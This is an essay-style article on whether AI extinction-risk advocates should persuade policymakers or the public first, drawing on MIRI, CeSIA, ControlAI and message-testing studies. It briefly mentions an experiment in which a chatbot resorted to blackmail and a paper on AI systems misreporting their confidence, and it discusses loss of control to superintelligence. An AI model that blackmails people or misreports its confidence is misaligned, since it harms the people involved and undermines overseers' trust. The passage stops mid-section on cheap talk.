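# Elite outreach on existential risk from AI: persuading policymakers and opinion leaders

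## What elite outreach is and how it came to be tried

Elite outreach on existential risk from AI is the effort to convince a small number of influential legislators, officials, scientists and commentators that advanced AI could end human life. Nonprofits and individual researchers do most of it. They have argued for years over whether elites or the general public should come first, and some address both.

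An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI the worry centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), written for a philosophy magazine, argues that an AI that improves itself also gets better at making further improvements, so it could quickly surpass human intelligence. It would then outdo people at science, strategy and gathering resources, and people could no more bargain with it than chimpanzees can bargain with people. The paper adds that a machine with almost any goal, even solving a famous problem in mathematics, would seek the resources that humans depend on. The argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious, only that it improves quickly and that its designers fail to give it goals that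 are safe for humans, and plenty of people doubt one or the other. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a spring 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

### Audiences and outcomes

Elite outreach means trying to inform or persuade, directly, people whose position gives them unusual influence over policy or opinion. In December 2023, for example, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators invited sixteen people to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". One guest was Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)",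 insider slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

Mass outreach means efforts to inform or mobilise the general public, in the hope that politicians respond to it. For example, ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The two kinds of outreach overlap, because mass outreach can also reach elites. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME magazine that was the most viewed page on its site for a week. Stewart notes that the article also led to questions at a White House press briefing.

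"Elite" covers people with quite different powers. Legislators vote on laws and budgets and can summon company executives to hearings; ministers propose bills, direct agencies and negotiate treaties. Both groups are short of time, and MIRI (2024) took the view in its communications strategy that some of them lack the background to check claims about AI for themselves.

Outreach groups are therefore also interested in politicians' staff and career officials, who cast no votes but draft bills, write ministers' briefing notes and often decide who gets a meeting. MIRI had particular hopes for advisers with national security experience, reasoning that some of them think carefully about risk for a living.

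Opinion leaders are people whose judgement others follow, such as a noted scientist, an editor or a bishop. They have no formal power, but they can make a position respectable enough for a politician to hold. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes how the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed a public debate in 2026 by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. This changed no law, but a senator who wanted to say the same thing could then do so at slightly less political risk.

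Advocates report many kinds of success with these audiences, and four outcomes need separating.

Access, such as a meeting, a briefing or an invitation to testify, is the easiest result to count. Stated support is a public act of agreement, such as a speech or a signature. The best-known case is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of scientists and several heads of AI companies signed in 2023. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" but did not commit to any bill, budget or treaty.

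Changed belief means a person now thinks the danger is more probable or urgent than before. Outsiders can seldom observe this, because they would need to know what the person thought beforehand and then get a candid answer from someone who may have reasons to be polite. Changed policy means a law, treaty, regulation or official decision that would have been different without the campaign. The campaign's influence is hard to establish because governments act for many reasons at once.

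The four also don't have to come in order. A legislator can vote for a bill because constituents demand it while privately thinking the danger is absurd. MIRI's strategy, however, assumed that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood for themselves that misaligned superintelligence (a system whose goals conflict with human survival) would kill everyone, including their own children. Advocates of mass outreach tend to care less about what politicians believe, as long as voters are watching how they vote.

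Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, at the institute's offices in February 2026. On 30 April he hosted an online forum titled "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". MIRI now had access to a senator and his unusually plain public support. But at the forum Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat and that countries had agreed no treaty. If the target was the Senate, its beliefs had not visibly shifted by then and its policy had not changed. It is also hard to tell how far Sanders's own beliefs had changed. Transformer points out that he built his career on opposing unaccountable billionaires, so he might welcome a warning about AI companies without having changed his mind about very much.

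### The question Muehlhauser asked in 2013

The need for elite outreach depends on what elites would do without it. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk had long been discussed, whether decision-makers could handle the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary.

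He opened with reasons for concern, among them that AI might arrive suddenly and leave little time to prepare. He then set out a case for hope, which borrowed its structure from the researcher Carl Shulman and which he said he did not endorse. The case has three steps. First, if visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, much as governments acted on the risk from asteroids and spent large sums on climate change. Second, such signals are likely, because progress in speech, vision and games has mostly been smooth, and insights often take years of tinkering to become useful. Third, any safety measures elites take will probably suffice, because leaders can find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and states can overcome an arms race.

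Muehlhauser objected to each step of this argument. He said elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and cited the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. He had also used climate change as evidence for the optimistic view. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and he expected any measures elites took to fall short.

Under the hopeful case, selfish people would be more cautious about AI than about climate change, since a runaway AI would spare nobody. One reader replied that this was plainly false, because whoever slows down loses money and the chance to be first, while the harm from not slowing down falls on everyone, exactly as with carbon emissions. Another suggested asking which earlier problem AI resembles. Governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because the ban was cheap, but they have balked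 at the cost of cutting carbon dioxide, even though the remedy is equally simple on paper. A third reader worried that methods that control weaker systems would lead elites to trust them on stronger ones. If so, visible signals could mislead elites by looking reassuring early on.

In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) gave his own answer, "probably not", and said the question deserved more investigation. He and two interns had collected stated opinions from people who had written on the subject, but he warned that the collection did not represent any particular group and was not strong evidence of what was true. It is useful mainly as a record of what people disagreed about.

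The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. The economist James Miller thought that even well-informed elites would fail. Two rival states might both see the danger and both want to go slowly, yet each would gain by going fast if the other held back and would fear being left behind if the other did not. Private investors had a stranger incentive. A bet on a dangerous AI project either pays off or ends the world, and in the second case the lost money no longer matters. (Robin Hanson, another economist, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely.)

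On the other side, Jonah Sinick, a former charity analyst, pointed out that the world had used only two nuclear weapons despite possessing more than ten thousand, and that even people with no interest in the far future have reason to prevent a global catastrophe. Paul Christiano, later one of the best-known AI safety researchers, expected serious onlookers to see human-level AI coming well in advance, and governments to grow more concerned as its approach became obvious. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation had set off a round of public warnings, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement concerns the size of the danger and does not show that his forecast about governments was wrong.

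One reader of the follow-up wondered whether any of the people quoted had ever met a politician. He cited Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had met politicians and found them thoughtful and well-meaning but mostly occupied with defeating the other party. If Brin is right, much would depend on whether AI risk reached them as a partisan issue.

### MIRI turns from research to persuasion

Although MIRI doubted that elites would handle AI wisely, it spent most of the next decade on the technical problem rather than on persuading legislators. It reasoned that the wisdom of elites would matter less if someone found out how to build a safe superintelligence. By December 2020 Soares had conceded that the institute's main line of research since 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a new direction.

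MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024 in its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. It had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low base, because the public and policymakers were more receptive to its argument than it had expected once ChatGPT was in wide use. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted the Senate forum at the start of 2023. MIRI's new first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its communications would serve that objective, and its research would continue at a lower priority. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, adding that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

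Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote, partly over which elites to approach and with what material. She thought that research remained the institute's comparative advantage and that the field lacked solid technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside the AI companies. She expected such arguments to achieve more than public-facing philosophy. She also expected that, within one to three years, influencing the companies would achieve more than regulation.

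The communications strategy that followed in May 2024 put policymakers and their staff first, but MIRI considered an approach aimed only at them expensive and probably insufficient. It would also address policymakers' advisers, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. MIRI planned to be blunt, although several people had advised it to be diplomatic and save its credibility. It replied that other groups already did this, that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but diluted the message in public, and that ordinary bargaining would reduce any bill to a useless compromise. It accepted that bluntness might close some doors for a while. It also ruled out investing in protests and grass-roots campaigns because it had no special talent for them.

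The turn was financially modest. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years. The largest product was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) described the book and many conversations with policymakers as central to its work that year.

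### The drive for a mass audience in 2026

The wider field had avoided the public for longer, partly on purpose. Researchers, executives and the officials they knew talked in private, partly because they feared that publicity about superintelligence might start a race to build it, according to Transformer. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), written as a warning, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which produced a supply of trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

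It had not made the public worry, at least about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. By early 2026 several organisations had decided to reach the public directly, through media people already used. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took on about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The group included former climate activists and a reviewer of romance novels. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit in the field, funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

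ControlAI found it far easier to reach people through established creators than to build its own audience. Its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views across 2025 and the first months of 2026, while a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. Views don't show whether anyone changed their mind, though. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship and still said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Another video maker, Drew Spartz, had a failed video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. He changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

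Opponents of regulation were also paying creators. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a fundraising network of technology investors and executives, reportedly offered creators thousands of dollars a video to praise American AI and warn about China's (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, relaying a WIRED investigation).

MIRI moved some way in the same direction. It started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, robots and privacy in the hope that people who come for those topics will also read its coverage of extinction. Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026. MIRI had earlier declined to invest in demonstrations, but by June its newsletter was telling subscribers where to register for the next one. The same newsletter asked them to write to their political representatives in support of an international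 halt, so its mass outreach was also a way to reach policymakers.

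## The arguments for approaching elites first, and the arguments against

MIRI and ControlAI now address both policymakers and the public, but a small organisation still has to decide where its next hire or grant goes. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on LessWrong, argues for putting policymakers and experts ahead of the public. Its author answers objections and admits being unsure of several answers. Other writers have added premises to the argument, and critics have disputed nearly all of them.

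### The case for elites first

The case for approaching elites first starts from how few people make the decisions. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials, put the number at between 100 and 1,000 worldwide. About a hundred set the direction. Around them are the staff, advisers and leading journalists who draft, enforce and explain policy. Convincing a president doesn't remove the need to convince these people, because a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers'. The post ranks policymakers by commitment. At level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, at level 1 they are convinced of the existential risk, at level 2 they push for safety, and at level 3 they do so at some personal sacrifice. CeSIA's head guesses that at least a third of the policymakers met in international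 forums had not reached level 0.

That is the impression of one advocate, who admits the conflict of interest in the post. Gabriel Alfour (2026) gives the same diagnosis in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, but he too has an interest, since he devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators. He thinks most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that groups who worry about looking respectable are preparing for a debate that hasn't started.

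However, even if only a few people may be needed to sign a law, many others limit what they can sign. In the discussion under *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI*, one reader expected a president who saw AI as a threat to his own family to act vigorously. Another replied that countless niche groups each believe their issue is the ultimate threat, and that showing a president the truth as they see it seldom makes him act. The first reader is right that this danger, if real, would threaten the president too, but that only helps once he believes it, and advocates for other urgent causes are competing for his time.

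Low salience is also supposed to help. *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post on the work of the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, quotes his definition of an issue's salience as "its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". Where voters are indifferent, elites and institutions settle the matter, so an advocate who persuades them does not need to persuade anyone else. But Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that the elites who win are organised company managers, who rely on lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators more than on donations. AI safety nonprofits can hope for some of that deference because they employ people who understand the technology, but AI companies employ more such people.

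The LessWrong post replies that bureaucrats have quietly handled some of the worst risks, such as biological weapons and asteroids, without any popular demand. This is weak evidence, since no industry profits from asteroids. The post's better examples are President Biden's executive order on AI and the American export controls on advanced chips. Voters had little to do with either, and the export controls cost American companies sales. But the controls served a goal that officials already held, which was to stay ahead of China. Advocates of an international halt to superintelligence would have to overcome the companies' opposition in private without any such goal to help them.

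Private briefings can also include detail that slogans can't. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy commentator Anton Leicht argued that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and that the best guesses soon go out of date. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, its main demand would have been unworkable by then. A few specialists can change their minds quickly, whereas members of a movement tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. Nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of extinction, so the members also can't see whether they are winning. By contrast, road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

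I think Leicht's argument works better against a movement for technical regulation than against one for a halt.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, says his group welcomes anyone who accepts its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. "Pause" is a simple demand that doesn't change with each new model.

Advocates of approaching elites first most often warn that AI safety could become a partisan issue. According to the LessWrong post, if the public divides into pro-safety and anti-safety camps, the anti-safety party becomes harder to work with, and the other party's ideology starts to shape which safety measures anyone considers. There are early signs of a divide. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used the AI model Claude to search for statements by members of Congress about artificial general intelligence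 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Awareness of AGI showed no obvious party split, but existential risk was "partisan at the tails". Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members, so many of them may not have taken a side.

But elite outreach can divide the parties even when the public isn't involved. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a Washington advocate attributed Republican opposition mostly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. The advocate said that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, even in 2025, and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. The advocate also complained that the field had ignored advice to insist on co-sponsors from both parties. The LessWrong post concedes that AI became a partisan issue before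 anyone had tried hard to involve the public, but maintains that a public campaign could make things worse.

Leicht adds that a manufactured movement would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. He credits the vote to real popular opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, among others. Had AI safety donors organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. Experts would suffer too, because outsiders would blame them for the protesters' worst behaviour. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer, and PauseAI had to condemn the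 attack.

Radicals sometimes help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, points to Insulate Britain. Its road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people can tell radicals from moderates, but he doubts they could in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. However, he credits public opposition with defeating the moratorium, so his own example weakens the case for relying on briefings.

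The last premise is that elites are few enough for advocates to reach. By the CeSIA post's figures, AI safety governance has about 500 people outside technical research, and about a fifth of them do advocacy. That makes roughly 100 advocates for 1,000 influential people, or ten each, which seems manageable compared with reaching an electorate of millions. But the same post estimates that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff achieves "almost nothing", because busy people take up an issue only after hearing about it repeatedly from independent sources. Advocates may therefore be unable to hold enough meetings.

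### The case against

AI companies get far more meetings with officials than advocates do. In 2023 senior European Commission officials met industry about AI seven times as often as they met civil society, according to the CeSIA post. If private persuasion favours whoever meets officials most often, advocates should prefer to argue in public. American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice.

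Other research is less encouraging about voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a mid-2026 post by a technology founder new to the field, cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions in which the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect. The founder answers that the study describes issues that get little public attention, and that votes win the more prominent fights. That may be right, but it is a convenient reading, and gun control, one of the most prominent issues in American politics, seems to be a counterexample. Those who favour approaching elites first can also reply that, if Alfour is right that officials mainly lack information, advocates don't need as many meetings as the companies do.

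Information may not be enough to persuade politicians if acting on it would lose them votes. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a post from April 2026, asks people who dismiss electoral politics how a strict worldwide regime of the kind Yudkowsky wants could pass without a movement behind it. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with organised constituencies. The LessWrong post replies that politicians have other reasons to act, such as protecting national power and avoiding a future scandal. Those reasons might be enough for safety testing, which few voters would resent. A halt would mean giving up products, investment and possibly a lead over China, so concern for national power could work against its advocates. The groups with the largest demands therefore most need public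 support, while a group that wants a technical standard may not need it.

Officials also leave office, and their successors can reverse their policies. By late 2025, Transformer reports, insiders could point to Biden's order, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump had rescinded the order, and the EU was set to weaken and delay its law. Britain's Online Safety Act has faced more public opposition but has lasted better. The technology founder notes that more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it and Wikipedia took the government to court, yet Parliament rejected repeal and ministers have since tightened the law. The founder attributes this to support for child safety in every party. But the AI Security Institute was still testing models in mid-2026 without any mass movement to defend it. Insiders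 who worry about the next election might do better to ask for an institution with staff than for an order that a successor can cancel.

Some people object to private persuasion even where it works. The technology founder writes that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room". *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes that advocates meet people as equals in town halls, unions and churches, and build on a shared worry about concentrated power. Secrecy also makes people suspicious. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reached no consensus on the field's mistakes, but insularity was a common theme. One of them, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same behaviour as deliberate power-seeking.

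The obvious defence is that talking to elected representatives is part of democracy, and that voters can remove those who listen to the wrong people. This defence is weaker for unelected officials and for private advice. Advocates could partly answer the objection by publishing what they tell officials, but donors would still decide which advocates could afford to approach them. A mass campaign also has this problem if it recruits people who are angry about a data centre's water use and then presents them as supporters of a treaty on superintelligence.

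### Whether warnings recruit racers

An advocate who warns elites about superintelligence also tells them that AI could become immensely powerful. This may create new competitors, because some listeners may believe in the power but doubt the danger, while others may believe both and decide that the technology had better be in their own hands.

The usual example is OpenAI, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated its founding. This supports the claim that a warning can inspire someone to build the thing it warns about, but it doesn't show that the warning made the race worse. That would be true only if the founders probably wouldn't have started a laboratory otherwise, and if the laboratory did more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe. The book's partial influence on the founding doesn't establish either condition. Google already owned DeepMind, so there was a commercial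 race to join even without Bostrom's book.

The case is also an imperfect test of elite outreach, because Bostrom's book was addressed to the public. If it led people to join the race to build AI, that was because it happened to reach readers with the money and connections to act on it.

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR and another of the 17 experts, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. His comparison makes OpenAI harder to dismiss as a one-off. But people who expected early on that AI would be enormously important were more likely both to worry about it and to start companies, so worried people could have founded the leading AI companies even if no warning had changed anyone's plans.

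With politicians, the risk is a race between countries. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes both parties in Congress as fixated on China. A senator who learns only that superintelligence will decide the balance of power has a reason to want America to build it first. He has much less reason if he also believes that nobody could control it, since the winner would die with everyone else. On this view, it is dangerous to brief politicians on how powerful AI will be while neglecting the problem of control.

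### The argument of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for going to the public. They accept that elites and institutions decide issues that get little public attention, but they expect those elites to favour faster development, given the strength of the technology lobby and the Trump administration's sympathies. They conclude that campaigners must mobilise the public by talking about something other than extinction. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, so, like CeSIA's head, they are recommending their own line of work.

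Their main survey, in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI specifically, only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity, while 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Of all respondents, 33% thought that AI developers had the public's interests in mind, but 42% thought they did not.

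Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of deaths linked to chatbots, and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

The team surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely, and the one that would make them least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs came first on average, and those about children also did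 well, with the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of six.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the result. The small number of messages is a bigger weakness. Without one message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme's score rose to about zero, the point at which people chose messages as best and worst equally often. Three messages about extinction are a weak basis for judging every possible way of talking about it. The method also measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people.

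In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The jobs theme, which won the message test, might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

The paper offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

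They also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They asked respondents in the five countries to place themselves between opposed statements on fifteen questions, reduced the answers to a smaller set of underlying attitudes, and used a statistical model to sort respondents into twenty groups. Two groups were especially interested in AI and ready to take part in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI heavily and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, more affluent and worried about society at large, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

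None of this quite shows that the public must be mobilised. If elites decide quiet issues, one could just as easily infer that advocates should persuade the elites. The authors rule this out by also claiming that those elites will side with industry, but they didn't test whether briefings could change that. Culpepper's work and recent American policy give them decent grounds for pessimism. However, they also call public mobilisation "necessary", and chip export controls are a fair counterexample for at least some kinds of policy.

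The alternative of campaigning to the public also needs evidence. The message test shows what people say would persuade them, but nobody has yet shown that a campaign using those messages can move AI up the public's list of national problems. The jump in searches followed deaths, lawsuits and news coverage, which campaigners can't produce when they need them.

The pressure also has to produce the right laws. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over chatbot suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with larger dangers. They call this only a possibility, and warn that politicians might stop at age limits. The Online Safety Act is some precedent for broader laws. The technology founder traces part of it to the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father campaigned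 against the content that Instagram had shown her, and the Act now covers much more than that harm, though still only harm online. An international halt would be a much bigger step from chatbot safety, and a group that wants one can't assume that audits will lead to it.

The paper gives good reason not to open with extinction when speaking to the general public, but it doesn't settle whether to approach the public before elites.

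### Whether to say "extinction"

The technology founder reports a similar result from a trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults and published in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms and then said how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies, run in different countries with different methods, had different results for jobs, but extinction came last in both.

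The founder sees the same thing in public campaigns. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because residents know their town can refuse a building, but 1,800 people in Pennsylvania can't stop superintelligence. They might have stayed home from a protest against superintelligence for that reason alone, however moving its message.

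Surveys are less clear on whether years of warnings have worked. The founder says Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60% across various polls. Question wording may explain the difference, but the disagreement makes either figure a poor basis for a strategy.

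Nate Soares argues for talking about extinction in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online companion to his and Yudkowsky's book. He says people notice when advocates push an issue they privately consider secondary, and stop trusting them. Measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI, won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also be no time to lead people gradually from small dangers to large ones. Soares also thinks the caution is unnecessary. He recalls dinners at which guests "concerned about AI" raised the threat of AI-assisted terrorism, and a sitting elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out within three years.

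The story shows that some officials are ahead of the people lobbying them, but not how many, since a politician who agrees to dine with Nate Soares is probably more open to the subject than most.

If the groups most worried about extinction use euphemisms with officials, probably no one else will tell officials about the risk. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The groups feared that officials would stop reading if the text mentioned a risk the officials didn't believe in, so the final version named no risk. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own version. It also searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and found "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

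The technology founder favours the natural compromise of talking to legislators about extinction and to the public about nearer harms. This fits the evidence fairly well, because the trials tested what would mobilise ordinary people, not what would inform a minister. The founder also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

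But legislators read the news and voters can read legislators' speeches, so a group with a different message for each has to be comfortable with both audiences hearing both. A campaigner can tell both that AI threatens jobs now and may threaten lives later, but one who talks about jobs only because warnings about extinction poll badly will meet the distrust that Soares describes.

### Alarm that comes too early

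Outreach to elites may also succeed too soon. Some people in the field worried about this in 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads signed warnings about extinction. If truly dangerous AI was still twenty years away, by 2028 people would have seen many useful products and some familiar harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. Politicians who had spoken up would look foolish and be reluctant to speak again as the real danger approached.

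Optimists replied that AI would keep doing startling things, so nobody would think the subject lacked substance. Pessimists answered that startling and useful products would make the danger seem less real. So far there has been no general embarrassment. The CeSIA post counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. This gives the optimists some support, but the worry was about a period of twenty years, and the count covers only about three.

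The usual remedy is to say plainly that nobody knows the date and that preparation takes years. This is easier to do in a private briefing than on a placard, and it spares politicians from staking their reputations on a forecast, which is some reason to approach elites first. Waiting is also risky, since officials may need to hear a message many times before they absorb it, and advocates who hold back until the danger is obvious may have no time left to repeat it.

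### Using both routes

Many people in the dispute now hold some version of the view that each route needs the other. The technology founder wants the public to make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts to turn that pressure into laws that work. California's privacy law is one of the post's better examples. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, campaigners threatened to put a strict measure to a public vote. Legislators passed their own law within a week to keep it off the ballot, so voters created the pressure without having to settle every detail.

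Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes as a model the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined work on members of Parliament with growing popular support. The campaign took twenty years to get from the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. That pace will discourage anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Even Leicht sees some role for outside pressure if it comes from narrow groups with their own concerns, such as artists worried about copyright or young people worried about abuse.

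A post by CeSIA's head describes changing policymakers' beliefs and creating public incentives as "mostly independent" processes that both matter. This view is weaker than the mixed one, in which each needs the other, though the two are easy to confuse. If the processes are mostly independent, an organisation can work on one and ignore the other without wasting its effort. If each needs the other, a briefing should achieve much more where voters are already pressing for action, and a campaign should achieve much more where legislators already understand the danger.

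A fair test would compare similar legislators who receive the same briefings, some with an active campaign in their constituency and some without. It would count against the mixed view if the campaign made no difference to what the briefings achieved, and count more heavily if the campaign drove one party's legislators away. It would also count against the view if a government imposed lasting limits on the most advanced AI, over the companies' objections, while voters were paying no attention, or if public anger alone led legislators who had never taken loss of control seriously to pass a law that dealt with it.

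## How far a credible warning should move an informed outsider

Legislators have to decide how much to trust a speaker before a briefing can change their beliefs. The hardest people to persuade may be informed outsiders, who don't belong to AI companies or AI safety circles but already have a worked-out view of AI, technology or risk. A science editor, for example, may know that hundreds of researchers have warned of extinction and still put the chance of it at 10%. If one of those researchers then gives up a job to repeat the warning, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September 2026, the editor has new evidence, but it isn't obvious how much it should change that estimate.

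### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, but it can still carry information. In the classic model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), an informed sender gives a message to an uninformed receiver, who then acts on it. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI systems that misreport their own confidence, summarises the model's result that messages reveal less as the two parties' aims diverge, until they are mere "babbling".

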